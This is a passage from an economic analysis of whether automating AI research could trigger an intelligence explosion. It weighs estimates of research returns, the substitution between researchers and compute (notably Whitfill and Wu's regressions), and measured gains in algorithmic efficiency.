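| 1 or more | 1.2 | blows up at t = 5 |
| 0.8 | 1.08 | blows up at t = 12.5 |
| 0.67 | 1 | stays exponential |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | slows in percentage terms |

If efficiency initially triples every year, lowering π from 1 to 0.8 delays the blow-up from about four and a half years to more than eleven. Trammell gives no estimate of how fast parallelization technology improves and says researchers have barely studied the question. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed time. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show whether the useful size of a group can grow.

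Until someone runs such tests, the historical data can more easily count against an explosion than for one. If algorithms have improved more slowly than research inputs have grown, growth doesn't explode in Trammell's model either, but if algorithms have improved faster, the outcome still depends on parallelization. Trammell nevertheless thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion.

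### Weak links in past automation

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate how much slow tasks, which they call weak links, have held back fast ones in the American economy. In their model, machines or people can do each task, and the tasks are strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution of σ_T = 0.3. Across the sectors they study, machines improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs.

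Jones and Tonetti then estimate that private businesses would have lost at least 87 percent of their productivity growth up to 2023 if machines had improved just as fast but had never taken over any task that people still did in 1950. This is the Baumol effect from Tadepalli's model on the scale of a national economy. They also find that, just as capability alone falls short, handing a task to machines brings no immediate gain by itself, because companies switch when people and machines cost the same. The gain comes afterward, as the machines keep improving.

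The 87 percent is a rough figure. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT judge which tasks companies had automated in each decade, and they mark the numbers as preliminary. The loss is 57 percent with σ_T = 0.1. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave a month before this version, attributes around half of past growth to automation.

Their forecasts show how long weak links can delay an explosion. When they project the pattern of private business forward, with research also becoming more automated, economic growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. If every industry automated as fast as the computer industry has, incomes would become infinite around 2060, provided that machines could eventually do every essential task. The feedback in that scenario is about twice as strong as an explosion requires, yet the explosion still takes about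 40 years. If only people could ever do 3 percent of tasks, growth would eventually fall to the rate at which people improve at those tasks.

In an example that also applies to research, Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert matrices extremely quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI optimists' forecasts to economists' belief that weak links seriously limit growth.

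The speed of automation explains more of the difference between Tadepalli's results and those of Jones and Tonetti than σ_T does. With Jones and Tonetti's σ_T of 0.3 and Tadepalli's other baseline values, r_C falls from 3.45 to 1.9, still well above 1. But Jones and Tonetti find that machines took over only 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year in private business and 4.2 percent in the computer industry, while Tadepalli's figures imply 69 percent a year for AI research. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects automation to come earlier than Jones and Tonetti do, so it predicts economic growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, against 13 percent in the fastest scenario it cites from them.

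AI research is done mostly on computers, so it could plausibly be automated faster than retail or farming. But a rate sixteen times that of the computer industry is a lot to infer from well-defined test tasks. If AI takes over research more slowly than METR's horizons suggest, people could be the slower input, even though efficiency has the lower return in most of Tadepalli's draws.

Trammell's limit would be harder to find in historical data. He thinks that ways of dividing up research have usually improved fast enough, and that a lack of researchers and other inputs was the tighter constraint. No country's research workforce has ever grown a thousandfold in a few years, so the past offers little evidence about how many researchers can usefully work at once.

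### Adding a third input

Suppose that a laboratory needs AI labor, people for the remaining tasks, and experiments, and that all three are complements. Effort then follows the slowest of the three, so the condition for blow-up becomes:

the smallest of r_E, r_C and r_exp is above 1

The earlier proof for two efficiencies extends to this case. As research accumulates, labor grows at a pace set by the smaller of r_E and r_C, and experiments grow at a pace set by r_exp. Parallelization adds another return. In the simple extension of Trammell's model, this return equals πλ/β, which is 1.2 when φ = λ = 0.6 and π = 0.8.

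With r_E = 1.07, r_C = 3.45 and r_exp = 0.75, growth does not accelerate without limit, and doubling r_C would not change that. If labor and experiments instead combined with an elasticity of 1, while human-only tasks remained complements to AI labor, the weighted average of r_exp and the smaller labor return would have to exceed 1 for growth to accelerate without limit. With equal weights and r_E = 1.07 as the smaller labor return, r_exp would have to exceed only 0.93.

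A third condition would lower the 49 percent by less if the returns tend to be high together. In Tadepalli's draws, the efficiency and capability conditions are almost independent. If they were fully independent, both would hold in 48 percent of draws (56 percent of 85 percent). If r_exp were above 1 in 70 percent of draws and independent of the others, all three conditions would hold in 34 percent. But some software improvements reduce the compute needed for both AI labor and experiments, so r_exp may well be high when r_E is. If r_exp were above 1 in every draw that meets the other two conditions, the share would stay at 49 percent.

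## Estimates of substitution from AI companies' spending

If r_exp is below 1 and the labor returns are above 1, the outcome depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and experiments. Whitfill and Wu were the first to try to measure σ for AI research, using company data from 2014 to 2024. Theirs was still the only estimate that Cunningham and colleagues listed when they reviewed the evidence in September 2026.

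### What a change in prices reveals

Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If chips can replace researchers, a company should buy far more compute per employee, and compute's share of its research budget should grow. If the company needs chips and researchers in fairly fixed proportions, it has little use for extra chips per employee, and compute's share should shrink as chips get cheaper. The table shows the response to a tenfold fall in the price of compute relative to wages.

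| σ | Compute per employee | Compute spending relative to wage spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 0.1 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 0.32 times |
| 1 | 10 times | unchanged |
| 2.58 | 380 times | 38 times |

To turn this into an equation, suppose that a company buys the cheapest combination of research compute, K_res, and human staff, H, that delivers a given research effort. With w as the wage and r as the price of compute (here not the return to research), the CES function gives:

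K_res/H = [γ/(1 − γ) × w/r]^σ

Taking logarithms makes it a straight line:

ln(K_res/H) = constant + σ ln(w/r)

Whitfill and Wu fit this line by regression and estimate σ from its slope. They give each company its own constant, so lasting differences between companies don't affect the slope. They also assume that AI systems contributed no research labor before 2025, an assumption they consider safe up to 2023 and borderline for 2024.

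### Where the numbers come from

The data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. Those years give 25 observations, one per company per year, although the full-sample checks in the paper's appendix use 27.

Whitfill and Wu take headcounts from PitchBook, a business database. They calculate each company's training compute by adding up Epoch AI's estimates for its notable models, and they repeat the previous year's figure if the company released no major model that year. They set research compute at one third of training compute throughout.

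Wages for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018 come from the companies' financial statements. Whitfill and Wu estimate the rest from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports, assuming that salary is 40 percent of total pay. The price of compute is the rental price of the chips each company probably used in a given year. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge how much of this is guesswork.

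### Two opposite answers

With raw compute as the experimental input, the estimate of σ is 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which would make labor and compute strong substitutes. With near-frontier experiments as the input, the estimate is −0.10 (standard error 0.18). Whitfill and Wu also simulated errors in the data based on how uncertain they were about each variable, which raised the standard errors to 0.68 and 0.30.

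The near-frontier version changes what the company is buying. An experiment that has to keep up with the largest models costs more as those models grow, so its price depends on training compute, K_tra, as well as on r. The equation becomes:

ln(K_res/H) = constant + σ ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) ln K_tra

The same data can support opposite conclusions because the price of raw compute fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth in training compute of four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Chips have become only about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, so the cost of a frontier-sized run has risen three- to fourfold a year. Companies meanwhile devoted a growing share of their research budgets to compute. They would do this if compute was getting cheaper and could substitute for labor, or if experiments were getting more expensive and compute and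 labor were complements.

Whitfill endorsed a similar summary from a reader, who also noticed that research compute per employee had not risen much since 2018. The reader therefore found the case for complements weaker than expected.

Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. This spending probably grew faster than its payroll, but that doesn't show which version is right, because a rising share for compute is consistent with both. Much of the money also pays for serving customers rather than for research.

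The model doesn't allow a negative σ, which would mean that a company uses more people per unit of compute when people become more expensive. But the estimate of −0.10 is well within one standard error of zero, so Whitfill and Wu read it as σ ≈ 0, or perfect complements.

They lean toward the near-frontier version because adding training compute to the raw-compute equation lowered the coefficient on prices from 2.58 to about zero. If the raw-compute equation were correct, they argue, the coefficient should not have changed. They admit that this logic is "far from airtight", because if both equations are wrong, the extra variable could make the bias worse. They conclude that compute could be a major bottleneck, but they changed their minds only modestly.

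Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings "inconclusive" and say it is unclear whether larger training runs increase the need for experimental compute.

### One ratio for every company and year

Research compute is the weakest variable, because Whitfill and Wu apply a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024 to every company back to 2014. In the raw-compute version, their measure of research compute per employee is therefore training compute per employee divided by three. Companies train larger models because these are more capable and sell better, which has little to do with replacing researchers. The slope of 2.58 could largely reflect this growth in model size.

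The fixed ratio is a bigger problem for the near-frontier version, in which the number of experiments is proportional to K_res/K_tra. Because that ratio is constant, the data contain no variation in one of the two inputs. Once the regression accounts for training compute, prices can explain only headcount. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that the lack of variation could make the near-frontier estimate badly wrong.

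Taken literally, the result also conflicts with the companies' hiring. If σ is zero, a company needs researchers and experiments in fixed proportions, so it has no reason to hire while the number of experiments stays constant. Yet Whitfill and Wu estimate that the staff of OpenAI and Anthropic grew by a factor of two to three each year between 2022 and 2024. Either the ratio of research to training compute changed, or researchers got better at learning from small experiments, or σ is above zero.

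The near-frontier equation gives a rough estimate of σ under the last possibility. With a constant number of experiments, headcount should grow in proportion to (price of an experiment/wage)^σ. σ is 0.5 if the relative price rises fourfold a year and headcount doubles, and 1 if both triple. These growth rates come from different periods and partly from different companies, so the range is only illustrative, but it is well above zero. The regression can produce an estimate near zero because it doesn't constrain the coefficient on training compute to equal 1 − σ.

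Another reader pointed out that the method greatly understates research compute. It implies that OpenAI used about $30 million worth in 2023 and 2024, but the company spent at least $1 billion on research compute in 2024 alone. Whitfill replied that if true research compute is q times the measured amount, q changes the constant in the equation but not the slope, as long as q is unrelated to w/r.

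The rival estimate for OpenAI puts the share for experiments at 90 percent, which would make the ratio 9:1 instead of 1:3. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar figures for Chinese companies and for the open OLMo 3 models. The same reply applies here, because a 27-fold error would leave the slope unchanged if it were the same for every company and in every year.

But q was probably correlated with w/r, because compute became cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and anything that drifted steadily over the same years is correlated with that ratio. If relative prices moved by 30 percent a year and q fell by 10 percent a year, the raw-compute estimate would be too high by 0.4. Whitfill himself thought the criticism should make people less certain of the results.

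The headcounts have a similar problem because they include product and operations staff as well as researchers. This biases the estimate only if researchers' share of staff changed. That share probably fell, because OpenAI and Anthropic both built large commercial businesses toward the end of the period. If so, compute per researcher grew faster than the data show, and the raw-compute estimate is too low.

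### What the robustness checks show

Whitfill and Wu repeated the estimates on parts of the sample and with other methods. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Sample or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimates | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
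| Local wages as instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |
| Adjusted compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

The near-frontier estimates stay close to zero or below it, but they all assume the same fixed ratio of research to training compute, so their agreement is not evidence that the ratio is right. The raw-compute estimates are less stable. Using only data from 2020 onward, the years most like the present, the estimate is less than one standard error above 1. The standard errors are probably too small, because most allow for correlated errors within each company, a method that works poorly with only four companies.

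The row for local wages accounts for companies choosing staff and compute together. If AI researchers become more productive in general, they can earn higher wages and each make use of more chips. Wages and compute per employee would then rise together, which would wrongly appear as substitution in the regression.

Whitfill and Wu also estimate substitution using only the part of the price change that local wages for skilled workers can predict, because local wages affect what a company has to pay but presumably not how AI research works. This barely changes the estimates. But in the near-frontier version, local wages predict relative prices only weakly (the F-statistic is 9.9, just under the usual minimum of 10). And if local wages rose steadily over the decade, this method can't separate their effect from that of everything else that grew.

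### Whether companies buy what research needs

The method also assumes that companies minimize costs at the listed prices. One reader guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its research output 1.5-fold and doubling its chips only 1.18-fold, yet the company spends more on chips. In the Cobb-Douglas case, spending on each input should be proportional to its contribution, but the reader found that the ratio of spending was off by a factor of nine.

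Whitfill answered that the best available figures were for OpenAI, which spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. Under the reader's guesses, these figures would still leave a gap of about 3.6, but the guesses may be wrong. Cunningham and his co-authors point out that spending shares at least show what a company believes about the value of each input.

The reader also listed reasons why the true prices could differ from the measured ones. Investment deals such as Amazon's with Anthropic may supply compute at non-market prices. Employees receive much of their pay in shares, which have risen several hundredfold in value since 2017. A fast-growing company may be limited by how many people it can train and manage. It may also buy chips to earn revenue, or to have them ready when AI can do research.

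Whitfill agreed that costs may not rise in proportion to the amount bought, because rapid hiring is disruptive and large buyers of chips get discounts. He also agreed that changes in this relationship over time would bias the estimate of σ. Including the previous year's staff in the regression might correct part of this bias.

Someone else objected that the model treats all workers as equally fast and skilled. Hiring more ordinary researchers may not make up for a lack of compute, even if much faster or more capable ones could. Companies can't hire many such people, so their spending is weak evidence about this kind of substitution. Whitfill conceded that the model leaves out differences in skill and speed. The objection resembles Davidson's complaint about manufacturing data.

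Even a perfect estimate for 2014 to 2024 might not apply to a laboratory with a thousand times more labor. Whitfill accepts that σ may change as the industry grows. He suggests that if σ started above 1 and later fell below it, progress could accelerate for a while and then fizzle out.

Researchers also can't simply add recent years to the sample, because headcount is becoming a poor measure of the labor that goes into AI research. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

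### An incomplete correction for better algorithms

Davidson's argument that better software makes experiments cheaper also affects the estimate of σ, because the price of useful experimentation has fallen faster than the rental price of chips. Whitfill therefore concluded that the raw-compute estimate was wrong. He assumed that algorithmic efficiency, A, doubles every eight months, included it in the relative price and got a σ of 0.89 with a standard error of 0.10 (last row of the table).

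The paper's appendix reports nearly the same number, 0.893, in a check on how compute prices are calculated. A note there describes the results as qualitatively similar to the main ones. That is hard to accept for the raw-compute version, because 2.58 means strong substitutes and 0.893 means weak complements, although 0.893 is only about one standard error below 1.

But the correction seems to be incomplete. If A multiplies the useful work that each chip does, it belongs in the quantity of compute as well as in its price:

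ln(A × K_res/H) = constant + σ ln(A × w/r)

The equation Whitfill posted has A only on the right-hand side. It treats compute as having become far cheaper without counting the extra experiments each chip could run, so it makes companies look less responsive to prices than they were. If all the quantities followed steady trends that match the two published slopes, the complete equation would give a σ of about 1.5.

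That figure is approximate, but it must be above 1. The original slope of 2.58 means that compute per employee grew faster than the relative price changed. Adding the same growth to both brings the slope closer to 1 but can't push it below 1. The correction therefore weakens the evidence for substitution without reversing it. It doesn't affect the near-frontier estimate, where A cancels out.

### Factories and research laboratories

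The manufacturing figure of 0.7 that Epoch AI borrowed and Forethought quotes comes from the economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval, who studied how American manufacturing plants combine labor and capital. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a study of labor markets in developing countries, cites their later range of 0.5 to 0.7 and cautions that it concerns traditional capital, not AI.

Oberfield and Raval had far more data than four AI companies can provide, but their estimate describes a whole sector. When wages rise, factories replace some workers with machines, and customers also switch to goods from factories that use less labor. This switching between factories has no equivalent within a single laboratory. Factory machines also make the product, whereas researchers use experiments to learn which ideas work. The estimate is a reason to take complementarity seriously, but it can't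 show whether better judgment reduces the number of experiments a laboratory needs.

In *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) estimated how American research and development combined labor with capital between 1968 and 2019, using patent applications to measure output. They put the elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.7 to 0.8, which makes them complements. They also found that the productivity of research labor rose by about 1 percent a year, while the productivity of research capital fluctuated with no such trend. In their view, the capital needed to find ideas has become scarce, rather than ideas themselves becoming harder to find.

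Sceptics expect this pattern in AI, with experiments as the slower input. But the equipment used in all American research is only a rough proxy for AI experiments, and patent applications are a poor way to count ideas. The ratio of capital to labor in American research also changed far more slowly over those fifty years than it would in a laboratory that suddenly gained a million AI researchers.

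OpenAI's spending can be used to convert these elasticities into limits on a speed-up. If the company minimizes costs, experiments account for 59 percent of its research effort, based on Whitfill's figures. The table uses that share to show how far unlimited labor could raise research effort if the supply of experiments stayed fixed.

| Basis for σ | σ | Largest increase in effort |
|---|---|---|
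| AI companies, near-frontier experiments | about 0 | none |
| American manufacturing | 0.5 to 0.7 | 1.7 to 3.4 times |
| American research and development | 0.7 to 0.8 | 3.4 to 8.4 times |
| AI companies, raw compute with incomplete correction | 0.89 | about 70 times |
| AI companies, raw compute | 2.58 | unlimited |

The estimates for other industries imply low ceilings, and the estimates for AI companies run from no increase at all to an unlimited one.

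### If σ is below 1 and experiments get cheaper

These ceilings are no longer fixed once experiments become more efficient. For any σ below 1, whether research can accelerate without limit then depends on whether r_cog and r_exp are both above 1, so a σ of 0.1 gives the same long-run result as a σ of 0.9.

The long-run condition changes abruptly around σ = 1. With r_cog at 1.5 and compute's share at 59 percent, r_exp must exceed 0.65 if σ is exactly 1, but must exceed 1 if σ is even slightly lower. A few dozen observations are too few to distinguish these cases. However, the two cases would differ little over roughly the first tenfold increase in labor.

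The implications of a low σ also depend on the evidence for it. If the evidence comes from manufacturing or American research and development, one can accept that labor and compute are complements and still expect an explosion, provided that r_exp is above 1. Whitfill and Wu's near-frontier estimate also assumes that experiments must grow with the largest models, so even a high r_exp may not be enough for an explosion.

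## Measurements of how fast experiments and AI labor get cheaper

When labor and experiments are complements, an explosion requires both r_cog and r_exp to be above 1, and nobody has observed either. To measure A_cog directly, researchers would need a unit for the research that AI systems contribute, and until recently these systems contributed very little. A_exp is even harder to measure, because experiments produce knowledge about which methods work, and no laboratory tracks how much of that knowledge each chip yields.

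Researchers instead measure two quantities that should move roughly with them. Training efficiency rises when training a model to a fixed level of performance takes less compute. It can stand in for A_exp because many experiments consist of training models. Inference efficiency rises when running a model at a fixed level of performance takes less compute. It can stand in for A_cog because AI labor comes from running models.

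### Where the stand-ins fail

Training efficiency is a poor guide to how fast experiments get cheaper when they mostly generate data. Suppose a team tests a new reinforcement learning method for mathematics, in which a model attempts many problems and training reinforces the successful attempts. Most of the chips may be running inference to produce the attempts. Cheaper inference then makes both the experiment and AI labor cheaper, so r_exp should be close to r_cog. Nobody outside the labs knows how common such experiments are, since the composition of experimental compute is "not clear", according to Cunningham and colleagues.

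These experiments also have a minimum size. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that reinforcement learning works badly on small models because they rarely succeed, which leaves little for training to reinforce. The cost of a useful test therefore depends on what it costs to train and run a model just capable enough to learn this way.

Most studies also count arithmetic operations, whereas A_exp and A_cog are defined per chip. FlashAttention, a faster way of organizing one of the main calculations in a language model, saves time and energy without reducing the number of operations. A chip can then run more experiments, but counting operations doesn't capture this gain. Such gains run out fairly soon. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

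Inference efficiency has the opposite problem, because a laboratory can improve it by using more training compute, either to train a small model for much longer than usual or to train it to imitate a larger one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that a tenfold saving in inference takes ten to a hundred times as much training compute. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips couldn't keep making that trade, so some of the recent fall in inference costs would not continue in a software-only explosion.

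### Yearly gains in training and inference

Trend studies compare models over time and attribute to better methods any improvement that growth in training compute doesn't explain. The usual baseline is a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who examined 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, which later authors round to a threefold gain each year. The table shows this estimate and three later or related ones, as reported by Tadepalli and by Cunningham and colleagues.

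| What became cheaper | Yearly gain | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Training language models on text | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Training image-recognition models | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 |
| The whole training process for language models | 3.5-fold | 2 to 37 |
| Running open-weight models at a fixed science score | 3.2-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 |

(The last interval covers 90 percent and the others 95 percent.)

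The central estimates are close together, but their intervals are too wide for this agreement to mean much. The baseline may also be too high, because models with more compute tend to look more efficient. Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this could reduce the total gain since 2012 by a factor of ten, which would lower the yearly gain to roughly twofold.

Estimates vary more when they cover the whole training process, including stages after the initial training on text, such as reinforcement learning. Whitfill and two co-authors put the gain at 3.5-fold a year, while Ho, in 2026, put it at tenfold. A recent estimate might be higher partly because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Ho and a co-author estimated that this change alone was worth a tenfold increase in training compute. But reasoning models also take much more compute to run,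 so part of the gain in training came from a change that reduced the number of AI researchers a chip can support.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses current and past inference prices to track the price of reaching a given score on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. Prices can also fall because chips get cheaper or sellers accept lower margins, so the raw decline overstates the gain in efficiency. Another study found raw declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score.

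Tadepalli reports that Gundlach, Lynch and their colleagues used open-weight models to attribute about a 1.3-fold annual fall in cost to cheaper hardware and about a threefold fall to better algorithms. On the science test, the algorithmic part is 3.2-fold. This estimate depends strongly on which score they hold fixed, and Tadepalli cautions that it comes from a small set of models over a short period. It is still the most direct evidence on A_cog.

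### Retraining the old models

Trend studies can't show which changes produced the gains, or whether a small training run benefits as much as a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates both questions by training small models with old and new methods and comparing how much compute each needs to reach the same accuracy.

The first experiments changed one component at a time in a modern Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The components were the activation function, the representation of word order, the normalization of internal signals, the learning-rate schedule and the optimizer, which updates the network's weights. Most of these changes improved efficiency less than twofold, and the learning-rate schedules made almost no difference. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from the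 move to Transformers, gives a 21.7-fold improvement over the older type of network, but the combined improvement was only 7.9-fold because the gains overlapped.

To test whether the gains grow with scale, they next trained three kinds of model at a range of sizes. The largest had 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The three kinds were a modern Transformer, a "retro" Transformer with four components returned to their early forms, and an LSTM, which reads text one piece at a time and is the kind of network that Transformers replaced after 2017.

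The modern and retro Transformers improved with scale at nearly the same rate, so the newer components help about as much in large runs as in small ones. The LSTM fell further behind as the models grew. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach an easy accuracy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate the gap to 77-fold at the scale of 2017.

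The other gain that depends on scale came in 2022, when researchers at DeepMind replaced an earlier rule for dividing training compute between a larger model and more data. The two rules give similar results for small runs but different results for large ones. Assuming that laboratories had followed the old rule, Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the new one gave a 3.7-fold gain at the compute typical of notable models in 2023.

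At that scale, about 10^22 operations, they can account for a 3,360-fold gain since 2012. The move from LSTMs to Transformers contributes 352-fold, the new rule 3.7-fold and everything else 2.6-fold. At 10^16 operations, the gain might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law gives for hardware over ten years. Spread over eleven years, the gain is 2.1-fold a year at the larger scale and 1.3-fold at the smaller. With generous allowances for better data and better ways of splitting text into units, the small-scale gain is about 1.5-fold a year.

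The small-scale results are more reliable than the 352-fold figure, which extends curves from tiny models to runs with more than ten thousand times as much computing. A slight change in the slope for LSTMs would change that figure greatly. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test training data, which other researchers argue accounts for most recent progress. Their total falls short of the 22,000-fold gain they compare it with by a factor of 6.5.

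### If most experiments are small

A laboratory that runs mostly small experiments would gain much less from better algorithms than the threefold trend suggests. Over five years, improvement of 1.5-fold a year makes experiments about eight times as efficient, while threefold improvement makes them more than 240 times as efficient.

If an algorithm's advantage grows with the size of the run, a laboratory that uses the algorithm to reach the same result with a smaller run gets less of that advantage. Using results from an earlier version of the experiments, Forethought puts the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM at about sixfold at 10^15 operations and 28-fold at 10^17. On those figures, every tenfold reduction in the size of a run roughly halves the advantage.

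A_exp, however, depends on which experiments use the most compute. A laboratory might run a thousand tiny tests and three large ones, and the large ones could still use most of the compute. The rate for large runs would then be the better guide to A_exp, at least until the laboratory has to enlarge those runs to keep up with its newest models.

A deeper difficulty is that yearly gains may reflect growth in computing more than new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers that use mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each piece of text. They calculate that these models' efficiency grows 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers. The example involves no new inventions, so the measured progress comes entirely from larger runs, where an old invention gives a bigger advantage.

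Forethought estimates that if training runs had stayed at 10^18 operations, efficiency would have improved 155-fold from 2017 to 2025 instead of 21,400-fold, doubling about every 13 months instead of every 7. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the Transformer, so progress after its introduction would have been much slower. Even the 155-fold estimate may be too high, because it treats the benefit of mixture-of-experts as constant, while two other studies found that the benefit grows with scale.

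A simple equation from Cunningham and colleagues shows how a fixed stock of chips could stop progress. In it, capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is fixed at 100, better algorithms raise capability until A reaches 100 and capability reaches 10,000. Further improvements to the algorithms don't raise capability until the laboratory gets more chips.

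They also suggest that the past may be a poor guide, because laboratories were expanding their computing and so had much more reason to look for algorithms that work well at large scale than for ones that make the most of small runs. A laboratory that couldn't get more chips would have more reason to look for the second kind. Forethought adds that each new scale may open up algorithms that nobody could have found before. If so, there could be more to discover in an intelligence explosion that started from today's much larger runs than the historical rate implies.

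Cunningham and colleagues also mention that better algorithms cut the time needed to train a GPT-2-level model by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Training GPT-2 would count as a small experiment today, and the whole gain came after the invention of the Transformer. The figure isn't strictly comparable with those of Gundlach and colleagues, because training time also reflects how fully a program uses the chips, and their experiments stop at methods from 2023. Still, a gain of 2.5-fold a year is hard to reconcile with the view that small runs have barely improved.

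Gundlach and colleagues warn that an algorithm with a large advantage at the frontier may look unimpressive in a small test, or even do worse than the old method. Small tests would then miss some of the best ideas, which supports the sceptics' claim that near-frontier experiments are the scarce input. The Transformer is only a mild example, since a sixfold advantage at 10^15 operations is easy to notice.

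### From yearly gains to returns

A yearly gain says nothing about r until one knows how much research produced it. If efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates g_A and g_R, the growing difficulty of finding ideas must exactly offset the growing effort, so β g_A = λ g_R. The return to research is then:

r = λ/β = g_A/g_R

Ho and Whitfill apply this to leading AI companies since late 2022. They use continuous growth rates, in which a threefold yearly gain is ln 3, or 1.1. From OpenAI's figures they take 1.3 for the growth of research compute (3.7-fold a year) and 0.85 for staff (2.3-fold). Compute gets a weight of 0.67, the midpoint between 59 percent of OpenAI's 2024 research budget on a simple count and about 75 percent on one that includes shares given to employees and excludes staff outside research. The result is:

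g_R = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

r = 1.1/1.15 = 0.96

Raising the weight from 59 to 75 percent only lowers r from 0.99 to 0.93. Repeating the calculation with other assumed rates of efficiency gain changes r far more.

| Basis for the yearly gain | Yearly gain | r |
|---|---|---|
| Small training runs, with allowances for data | 1.5-fold | 0.35 |
| Larger runs, retraining experiments | 2.1-fold | 0.64 |
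| Ho and Whitfill's figure for training | 3-fold | 0.96 |
| Inference on the science test | 3.2-fold | 1.0 |
| Whole training process, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Whole training process, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.0 |

Several of these gains are from 2012 to 2023, while the input growth is from the years since ChatGPT's release. If research effort grew more slowly in the earlier period, the returns in the upper rows are too low. Cunningham and colleagues use threefold growth for both efficiency and effort, which makes their r equal to 1, but they describe their calibration as very rough.

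The calculation also treats each company as if it had discovered everything itself. Companies also use ideas from universities and from each other. Ho and Whitfill expect research outside the leading companies to have grown more slowly, so the true r is probably higher. Tadepalli mentions that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by about 23 percent a year. Using that rate for staff and the same rate for compute raises r from 0.96 to 1.17.

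### The threefold cut

Ho and Whitfill then consider a laboratory that gains AI researchers but no experimental compute. They assume an elasticity of 1. If only labor becomes more efficient, blow-up then requires (1 − ε) r > 1, where ε is compute's share. Setting ε to about two-thirds divides their estimates of r by about three, which puts all of them below 1.

If experiments gain as much as labor, the condition goes back to r > 1. If they gain less, the weighted average ε r_exp + (1 − ε) r_cog has to exceed 1. The table shows this average, using each published estimate as r_cog.

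| Basis for r | Only labor gains | Experiments gain half as much | Both gain equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, counting papers | 0.63 | 1.26 | 1.89 |
| Computer vision, counting papers | 0.42 | 0.84 | 1.26 |
| Language models, company inputs | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.58 |

The last row needs an adjustment because Ho and Whitfill count raw chips. If experiments had also been getting more efficient since 2022, useful experimentation grew faster than the number of chips, so companies put more effective research into the same gains. Adding 1.1 to the growth rate of compute raises g_R to 1.89 and lowers r from 0.96 to 0.58. The threefold cut no longer applies, but the return it was supposed to reduce is already much lower.

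This adjustment can't move an estimate across the threshold. If both efficiencies have always grown together and compute has a constant share, a return calculated from raw chips is λ/(β − ελ). It exceeds 1/(1 − ε), which is 3 in this case, exactly when the true return, λ/β, exceeds 1. A return of 0.96 from raw chips therefore implies no blow-up, whether or not experiments become more efficient.

The estimates based on paper counts don't need the adjustment if the number of papers tracks research effort, because better experiments would already show up as more papers. Whether the average exceeds 1 then depends on the answer to Davidson's question about experimental efficiency. Experiments would need to gain only about 30 percent as much as labor in language models, and about 70 percent as much in computer vision.

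If AI labor and experiments are complements, only the smaller of their two returns matters. If experiments gain half as much as labor, even the estimate for language models is 0.95, just short of 1.

### Published estimates of the return

Tadepalli lists several earlier estimates of r. Daniel Eth and Davidson compared efficiency gains with input growth across several fields. Davidson and Thomas Houlden focused on computer vision, and Ege Erdil and colleagues focused on computer chess.

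| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | several fields | none given | 1 to 4 |

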